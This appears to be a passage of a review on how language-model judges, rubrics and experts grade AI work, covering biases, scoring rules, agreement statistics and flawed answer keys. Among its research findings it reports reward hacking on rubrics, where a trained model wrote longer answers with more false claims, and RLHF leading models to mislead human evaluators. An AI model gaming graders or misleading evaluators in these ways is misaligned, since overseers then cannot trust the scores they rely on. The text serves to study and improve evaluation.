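In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much reference answers help language models judge responses to hard mathematics problems. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of a reliable rule-based checker, scoring agreement from 0 (expected by chance) to 1 (perfect). DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. A model nearly 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference answers, so having the answer mattered much more than the size of the judge.

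For some tasks, the judge needs source material instead. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but caught the error once it also had the passages.

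Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger set of claims. They averaged the share of faulty claims that a judge caught and the share of sound claims it did not flag, so guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the sources, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The best judge without the sources did far worse than the weakest judge with them, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

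### How an explanation changes the verdict

In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether explanations make this worse. They used 14 judges that can read images as well as text, and questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misdescribe. The main experiment had three steps:

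1. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 96 wrong and 84 right.
2. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference. It chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".
3. The judges graded the same answers again with explanations attached. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with its answer, and some were versions of that reasoning rewritten to persuade.

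| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The judges were poor graders even without explanations. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves. Explanations made them accept more answers, both correct and wrong, with no clear change in their ability to tell the two apart. The share of correct verdicts fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, so a developer who looked at overall accuracy would hardly notice a problem.

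The effect on the reported score is much larger. GPT-5.4 mini answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, but based on the rates in the table, the judges would on average have given it 66.5% without explanations and 78.3% with plain ones. A developer could therefore add about 12 points to the score by having the model explain its answers.

According to one of the explanations, Pakistan's line is lowest at the right-hand edge of a GDP per capita chart and Ethiopia's is just above it, so Ethiopia is second lowest. This sounds careful, but only someone who looks at the chart can tell whether each line is matched to the right country.

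An explanation apparently has to support the particular answer to mislead a judge. Empty phrases about examining the image carefully made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" when shown without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with the empty phrases.

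An explanation can persuade a grader without being manipulative. The persuasive versions used 41 techniques, including appeals to evidence, authority and emotion. On average they worked no better than plain explanations, and the most rhetorical techniques worked no better than the least rhetorical. This matters because models' answers routinely include explanations that aren't meant to deceive.

When the judges saw explanations, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so these models might resist better with more reasoning. But asking judges to reason before giving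 a verdict didn't remove the effect.

Knowing the answer only partly protects a judge from persuasion. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini deliberately wrote wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges could answer 93% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

Visual cues can add to the effect. On the second set of images, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 57.5% of those with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object the answer named, the judges rejected 50.3%.

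Cai and colleagues tried five prompt changes. The two most effective were telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers and telling it to work out its own answer first, but even these were unreliable. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another's by one point.

### Length, detail and order

Longer answers also tend to do well. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

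Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer summary can contain more of what matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content by padding answers without improving them. Three judges preferred the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals, so not every model favors longer answers.

A language model acting as grader can favor detail over accuracy. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), vision-language models compared pairs of answers about images and tended to choose the more informative one, even when it was wrong. They were right more than 65% of the time on the original data, where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to half, the models did only slightly better than guessing.

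Zarei and colleagues found that a judge's choice between two summaries of similar length often depended on the order in which they were presented. They showed each pair in both orders and made the judge pick a winner each time. The winner changed for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Swapping two summaries can't change which is better, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong whenever the winner changes. Allowing ties and having the judge consider each criterion separately reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44–65%.

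### Favouritism and shared mistakes

Researchers have often reported that judges favour their own output, but this bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that the preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had produced the work. When labels were added, judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it.

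Other recent results also count against a general rule that judges favor their own output. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one judge that had also written some of the summaries. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a judge built from one of the graded models undervalued that model's answers more than any other model's.

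The evidence is stronger that judges make the same mistakes as the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than others did, by about 2 percentage points on these questions and 7 in a larger comparison of 349 models. Some apparent favouritism may therefore come from shared mistakes.

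Shared mistakes lead a judge to accept wrong answers. Suppose a judge has no reference answer and accepts any answer that matches its own. Suppose also that it misses half of the questions that the graded model missed. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both missed, the judge accepts 30% of the model's wrong answers. If they chose their wrong answers at random, it would accept about 17%.

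Kim and colleagues graded models this way and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A better judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies.

Developers can check a sample of verdicts against known answers and use the results to correct the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half. This is a particular problem with the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

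Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap among judges with rubrics. Disagreement within a panel can reveal some errors, but not a consistent error that all the models share, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

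### The Polish appeal examination

A reference answer doesn't guarantee that a model will grade a long piece of professional writing well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the qualifying examination for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates receive the facts of a case and have two hours to write a reasoned ruling. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

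The official examining committee marked the models' rulings. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria taken from the committee's documents, along with the correct legal analysis of the case.

| Ruling written by | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for use of law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
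| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three rulings, but they passed easily with GPT-4o. The best and worst rulings were 29 points apart in the committee's marks and five points apart in GPT-4o's. The two sets of marks were close on language, at least for the two larger models, which got 7 out of 10 from the committee and 8 from GPT-4o. Most of the difference between the two sets came from the marks for law and for analysis of the facts.

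The committee found that the rulings applied legal provisions wrongly and sometimes cited ones that didn't exist. It said GPT-4.1, whose ruling came closest to passing, had "invented a problem not present in the case". One judge said this ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the committee had at first found the texts convincing.

GPT-4o had notes that should have exposed at least one error. According to those notes, a single member could hear the case, yet Karp and colleagues report that all three rulings named a panel of three. So GPT-4o had a reference but failed to use it properly.

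The study covers only three rulings and one judge, a model from 2024, so it can't show how often such failures happen or how a current model would do. The committee also knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made it harsher. Its members said the rulings were so much worse than human candidates' work that knowing this made no difference. The rulings also cited laws that don't exist, which bias wouldn't explain, though it might explain a few lost points.

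### What agreement with people leaves open

Developers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. They borrow a distinction from the social sciences, where a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A correlation with human ratings supports a judge's validity only if the ratings are themselves valid.

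A correlation between human scores and an LLM judge's scores doesn't show that both measure the same thing, and there is often reason to doubt that they do. Chehbouni and colleagues cite reviews which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently and gave human raters vague instructions. Studies of LLM judges added further inconsistencies. For example, human raters for the SummEval benchmark scored the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5, and their instructions defined fluency as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three later studies that tested LLM judges on these summaries, one kept that definition, one used its own and one gave none. They also used different scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100.

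A correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores also doesn't show what the judge is responding to. If accurate answers are usually well written, a judge that scores only the writing will agree with people about accuracy most of the time. It will fail on answers that are well written but wrong, which are the ones a developer most needs it to catch. The judge's own explanations aren't enough to establish what it responded to either. Chehbouni and colleagues note that studies have checked whether these explanations are coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

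Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. In the Polish examination, GPT-4o's totals correlate at about 0.8 with the committee's, even though they are 51 to 77 points higher. Three rulings are far too few for this to mean much, but Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same problem in a larger test. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers for ten required points each. Its totals correlated at 0.92 with the true ones, but it gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

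*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper without new measurements, so it doesn't show how often model judges are wrong. Its criticism of human ratings also applies to human grading, the main alternative to model judges. The case against relying on correlation is strong, but that doesn't mean a judge's verdicts are bad.

### Where judges do agree closely with people

For some judges, the evidence is much stronger than a correlation. Chandak and colleagues had people grade individual answers to questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks of difficult academic questions. Recent models given reference answers agreed with the human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. Both the people and the models only had to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, so vague criteria are much less of a concern.

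Language-model judges given reference answers can also do well in law. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked answers to legal questions against official answers and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It was, if anything, too strict, since it rejected 15% of the answers the raters considered correct and accepted about 3% of those they considered wrong. About 1.4% of the answers it passed were wrong by the raters' judgment.

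The difference from the Polish examination is probably due to the task. An official answer to a specific question gives a grader most of what it needs to know. A ruling can be wrong in many places, and the grader has to find each error and decide how serious it is. Chandak and colleagues likewise limited their human comparison to questions specific enough to have a single answer.

A reference may not help a judge grade work that can take many acceptable forms. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary instead of the original news article, it scored 55.2% at spotting faulty summaries, compared with 56.5% when it had neither. Giving it both was worse than giving it the article alone, because it then made many more false complaints. Judges also struggle with tasks that require expert knowledge. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which LLM judges agreed with experts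 on such tasks only about two-thirds of the time.

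## Rubrics: writing expert judgment down as criteria

For work that can be good in many ways, such as legal rulings or medical advice, experts can write a rubric instead of a reference answer. A language model or a non-expert can then mark answers without knowing the subject as well as those experts do. A rubric records the opinion of particular experts, as the virology test's answer key does.

### Writing and applying the criteria

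Benchmarks of professional work often have a separate rubric for each task. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted the criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer. An expert then developed them in detail, and at least one other expert in the same field checked their accuracy, clarity and weight. Senior experts also spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

Different graders should be able to mark a criterion the same way. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives a good example for an email declining a meeting, with two points for declining and proposing another time, two for a greeting and sign-off, and one for avoiding insults. Its bad example gives ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed", which leaves the grader to decide what those words mean.

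Even the email rubric doesn't say how many points to give someone who declines without proposing another time. *Xpertbench* and *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, avoid this problem by limiting each criterion to a single requirement. Judges often get criteria that combine several requirements wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* analysed 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all considered unmet. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some.

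An LLM judge usually marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a program then combines the marks. In *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of 70 workplace requests about spreadsheets, the judge can also open the spreadsheet and run code to check a claim. It must explain each verdict before giving it.

### One overall grade or a list of items

Some rubrics, such as the 1-to-6 scale for school essays in RAND's 2026 study, describe what each overall grade looks like. Others list items that the grader marks separately. A list seems easier to apply because each decision is smaller.

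Some evidence suggests that judges do better with simpler decisions. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had the model Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short answers to science questions. It matched the human grade 76% of the time when it chose between correct and incorrect, and 57% when it had five options. Five options leave more room for disagreement, but agreement also fell from 0.51 to 0.34 on a measure that allows for chance. With five options, the model was generally more lenient than people and often called irrelevant answers partially correct.

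Deng and colleagues also had the model grade each answer ten times and set aside answers for a person when the ten grades didn't agree closely enough. With two options, requiring closer agreement raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 77% to 81%, while the share set aside rose from 2% to 14%. With five options, accuracy rose from 59% to 64%, but the person would have had to grade 46% of the answers.

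Splitting an overall grade into items can also make grading worse. When Dev and colleagues had a language model break the essay scale into weighted sub-criteria, the grades from all five judges they tested moved further from the experts' grades. A likely reason is that the experts had graded each essay as a whole, so the weighted sum measured something slightly different.

### Adding up points or requiring every item

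The same marks can produce very different results depending on how a program combines them. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a benchmark of 750 life-science tasks, divides the points a response earns by the total available. In its 2025 review of patches, METR checked for five kinds of defect and counted a patch as complete only if it had none.

Suppose a patch works, is well documented and has clean formatting, but lacks adequate tests and is hard to maintain. It meets three of METR's five criteria. If the criteria are weighted equally and the points added up, the patch scores 60%, but it fails under METR's rule.

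*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, describes an intermediate rule from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2. Some items are critical, and failing any of them reduces the score to zero. Otherwise the score is the average of the non-critical items. The table applies all three rules to the patch above and to a patch that doesn't work but has no other defects. The critical item is whether the core function works.

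| Scoring rule | Works, but has poor tests and untidy code | Doesn't work, but is otherwise fine |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the points | 60% | 80% |
| Critical item first | 50% | 0% |
| Require every item | Fail | Fail |

Adding up the points gives the broken patch the higher score. Larger weights can prevent this, but someone has to choose them. METR's rule avoids the problem but doesn't distinguish a nearly finished patch from a hopeless one. *PPT-Eval* found that the critical-item rule often gave no credit for real progress, so it uses a softer version in which critical items matter most but partial work gets some credit.

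Published scores show how much a model's result depends on the scoring rule. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, was the best model on LifeSciBench in June 2026. It earned 57.6% of the points on average but reached the 70% pass mark on only 36.1% of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives both figures because a partly correct answer to a scientific question may still be useful. On 109 tasks, the model earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time.

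Garre and colleagues pass a response only if it meets every criterion, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of the time. One of their requests was for the codes that a set of medical forms uses for housebound patients and for arthritis. GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes and nothing incorrect. It failed because it met only four of the seven criteria, though it would have scored 57% with partial credit and equal points for each criterion. Anyone who used that answer to find housebound patients would have missed some, so the strict rule seems right here.

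Strict rules also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that a response meets, independently of the others. With 11 criteria, about the average in GDP.xlsx, the judge would reject 20% of perfect responses if a response had to pass every criterion. If the points were added up instead, the same mistakes would lower a perfect response's score by an average of two points out of 100.

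### RAND's studies of automated biology grading

RAND has twice tested whether a language model can apply experts' rubrics to biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an automated grader to score 11 language models. In preliminary checks, the grader matched human experts who used the same rubrics, but Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also found it hard to write rubrics that were clear and accounted for the order of steps. For example, a rubric with one point for each step of a cake recipe could give full marks to a recipe that puts the cake in the oven before adding the eggs.

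Dev and colleagues followed up in 2026 with 48 biology questions from Persaud and colleagues' work. Each question had its own list of 1 to 22 items, each worth one point. Three biologists with doctorates had graded one answer to each question, and Dev and colleagues treated the average of their grades as correct. Five language models and three non-experts then graded the same answers. The non-experts were research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology.

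The study measured accuracy by normalized mean absolute error:

normalized mean absolute error = average of |grader's score − experts' score| / length of the scoring scale

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so a score two points too high counts the same as one two points too low. Dividing by the length of the scale lets us compare questions worth different numbers of points. If a question is worth ten points and a grader gives 6 where the experts gave 7, the error is 0.1.

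| Grader | Whole rubric in one prompt | One item at a time | Rubric rewritten by a model | Prompt tuned by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Non-experts | 0.187 | – | – | – |

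GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric in one prompt was off by the equivalent of 1.2 points out of ten, and the non-experts by 1.9. But this is weak evidence that the model is the better grader. When Dev and colleagues compared three rounds of GPT-4.1's grades with the non-experts' grades, the gap was 0.053. Once they controlled for differences between individual graders, it fell to 0.015 and was no longer statistically significant. They calculated that the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.08 or more.

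More elaborate prompting often did worse. On the biology answers, marking one item at a time seemed to help the three weaker judges, perhaps because they handled long lists poorly, but it didn't help the two stronger ones. Elaborate prompting did much more damage on a set of responses to harmful requests, where the judge had to decide how far a model had complied. GPT-4.1's error there was 0.098 with the original rubric, 0.436 with a rubric that a model had rewritten, and 0.469 with a prompt tuned by software. Dev and colleagues suggest that the rewriting added noise and that the tuned prompts overfitted to artificial examples, which probably didn't resemble the real responses.

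These results don't show how well the same judges would evaluate a strong model's answers, because all 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and now old model. A current model probably makes fewer mistakes, and those it makes may be harder to spot.

Average error also doesn't show how often a convincing wrong answer passes. Suppose two judges grade the same ten answers, each out of ten points. One judge is off by one point on every answer. The other is right on nine but gives full marks to an answer that deserves zero. Both have an average error of one point, or 0.1 of the scale, but only the second has accepted a worthless answer.

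The expert grades may have a further problem. The non-experts used the same rubric as the experts and were told to mark whether each listed item was present. An answer that included every item but added a dangerous mistake could therefore have received full marks from everyone, with an error of zero.

### Rubrics written by physicians and scientists

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric-based benchmark in medicine. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, so a response can lose credit for doing something harmful as well as gain it for doing something useful.

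OpenAI also released 29,511 judgments for checking automated graders. In each, two to five physicians had decided whether a response met a particular criterion. Scores depend a good deal on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of clinical language models, replaced HealthBench's usual grader, GPT-4.1, with Gemma-4-31B. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the 1,000 hardest conversations. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation but stricter on general ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't make the scores comparable.

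A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), physicians developed a rubric for each case, and the benchmark adjusts scores for response length.

OpenAI's LifeSciBench has the most thoroughly documented review process of these benchmarks. Its 173 authors all had doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They wrote 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Experts reviewed every task at least twice, checking the facts and making sure the rubric didn't require anything the question hadn't asked for. If a task had no verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts in the field had to agree on one. A separate group of 453 experts then rated the finished tasks, and about 98% of them agreed the tasks tested the right skills.

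Reviews like these are good at finding wrong or unfair criteria. For *PRBench*, an independent expert marked every criterion in a finished rubric as valid or not, and the experts agreed 93.9% of the time. But a reviewer can approve every criterion in a rubric without noticing that an important one is missing.

### Errors that nobody listed

The main limit of a rubric is that it covers only the errors its authors foresaw. Listing the facts a good answer should include is fairly easy, but an answer can be misleading, irrelevant or subtly false in too many ways to list. All 18 criteria in LifeSciBench's published example award points for including something, so a response could add a mistaken recommendation without losing any points.

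*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested what happens when a model trains on such rubrics. A small model learned to answer medical questions, with a fairly accurate judge awarding points for each criterion. Three leading models then compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

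The judges also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is unsurprising, since 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for being accurate or leaving something out. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

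All the judges in this experiment were language models, so they may share blind spots. But they preferred the shorter answers, so the tendency of judges to favour longer ones can't explain the result. The rubrics came from an automatically generated collection, and experts might have written better ones. Still, the same pattern appeared on HealthBench, where physicians had put 76.1% of the weight on criteria that reward including things. The study didn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline. Training also puts unusual pressure on a rubric, so rubric scores may be less misleading for a model that has never trained on one.

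### Attempts to cover unforeseen errors

One remedy is to write more criteria about what an answer must not contain. Of the 791 criteria in *GDP.xlsx*, 140 forbid a particular mistake, such as giving amounts in pounds instead of dollars. Another 72 forbid anything outside the correct set, such as a criterion that a table list only the correct tenancies. The second kind is especially useful because whoever writes the criterion doesn't have to predict which wrong tenancy a model might add. But it works only when the answer is a definite set, and medical advice usually isn't.

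Criteria that forbid things also make it harder to add up points fairly. An empty response would meet about a third of the criteria in *GDP.xlsx* because it makes no mistakes. Garre and colleagues avoid rewarding it by requiring a response to meet every criterion, at least one of which calls for actual content.

METR's list of defects ended with a general item for anything else that would probably stop a maintainer from merging the patch. This item can catch a fault that nobody predicted, but only if the grader recognises it. METR still warned that patches might have problems that its five categories missed. A language model given the same item would have to rely on its overall impression, which is what a rubric is supposed to avoid.

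Other proposals concern training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits some criteria at every step so that the model can't keep working towards the same list. That should make a badly worded criterion harder to exploit, but it can't penalise an error that none of the criteria mention until somebody notices the error and adds it to the rubric. Some researchers therefore update rubrics during training, as new kinds of failure appear. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing such updates, along with more criteria for specific errors and a different balance of weights, but didn't try any of them.

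## How far experts agree, and when they are wrong

The case for expert review is that people who know the field are the most likely to notice errors that a test or rubric misses. It depends on three premises:

1. A check covers only part of the specification.
2. Some errors outside the check look right to a non-expert.
3. Knowledge of the field reveals those errors.

The faulty tests and one-sided rubrics described above leave little doubt that checks are incomplete, and better models haven't changed this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six current models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores. An employee's work has to be more than correct, so some of the models' work may have been free of errors, but it lacked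 something the benchmarks don't measure.

### Errors that look right

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the kinds of responses people prefer more likely. A response that only seems correct can be rated as highly as one that is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects people's ability to judge a model's work. Evaluators marked a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems, and the researchers checked their verdicts against the known right answers. After RLHF, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers was 24% higher on the reading questions and 18% higher on the programs, although nobody had trained the model to deceive. Because the evaluators had limited time, the study doesn't show whether they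 missed errors for lack of knowledge or lack of time.

More recent studies have found a similar weakness in language models that act as evaluators. Cai and colleagues found that model judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted one methodological flaw in each of 1,858 experiment proposals reconstructed from published machine-learning papers. Models then had to choose between each original and its flawed copy, and Claude Opus 5 chose correctly 77.9% of the time. The models tended to favour a flawed design when it looked more specific, transparent or conventional than the sound one. The benchmark itself has faults, since human reviewers judged only about 86% of a sample of pairs valid.

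Experts can be taken in too, as the Polish examiners were when they first read the AI-written rulings.

### Measuring agreement

It is harder to test whether knowledge of the field reveals errors, because often the only evidence that an expert is right is that other experts agree. Experts don't always agree, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the reference patches that their own projects had merged.

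The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict. If two reviewers each accept 80 of the same 100 patches and give the same verdict on 80 of the 100, their agreement is 80%.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but two people who accepted 80% of patches at random would agree often as well. Both would accept 64% of the patches (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

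kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows that it is so low because reviewer B accepted half of the 20 patches that reviewer A rejected. Anyone relying on these reviewers to catch bad patches should be more concerned than the 80% agreement suggests.

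Kappa also depends on how common rejections are. If each reviewer accepted 50 of 100 patches and they still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6. If each accepted 95 and they agreed on 92, kappa would be only 0.16, despite the higher agreement. It's therefore best to report both raw agreement and kappa.

Neither number measures accuracy. Two reviewers who learned the same mistaken rule can have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong.

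### Professionals comparing work in GDPval

OpenAI has measured agreement among professionals in a wide range of jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which experienced professionals had built from their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared models' work with a human expert's, without labels to show which was which. A comparison scored 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The measure of agreement was:

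agreement = 1 − |one grader's score − the other grader's score|

If one grader records a win and another records a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, while agreement between the experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5 was 65.7%.

The automated grader agrees with experts nearly as often as they agree with each other, but some of this agreement is due to chance. If graders choosing at random would agree about half the time, the experts were 21 points above chance and the automated grader 16. Chance agreement is higher when one side nearly always wins. For example, experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in 12.5% of cases. Leaving out ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random that often would agree 78% of the time. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, although Patwardhan and colleagues note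 that weak work is also easier to tell from a professional's. They considered kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, a poor fit for scores with three ordered levels. Weighted kappa can handle such scores and would have helped here.

To see what 71% agreement might imply about accuracy, suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert finds the right answer with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

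agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

For 71% agreement, the experts' accuracy, *a*, is about 82%. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than that. Some of GDPval's comparisons may have no right answer, because graders also considered style, layout and relevance, and competent people can differ on those.

OpenAI also had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's version better. In another 29% they called it bad or catastrophic, and most often they found it usable but weaker than the human's.

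*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval's tasks with a newer automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and found similar agreement. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also write answer keys, and a key can be wrong even if nobody has disputed it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that now has 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. One of the company's agents and several independent specialists compared the official answers with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos,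 2025) reports that the audit found about 30% of the answers directly contradicted by peer-reviewed literature and about 50% supported by it, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

Hurried review is one explanation for the wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

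The makers selected questions that leading models got wrong, which probably increased the share of questions with wrong keys. When a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question is kept. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. The web-search screening of the virology test could have had the same effect, but the effect is much stronger when a filter removes most of the sound questions.

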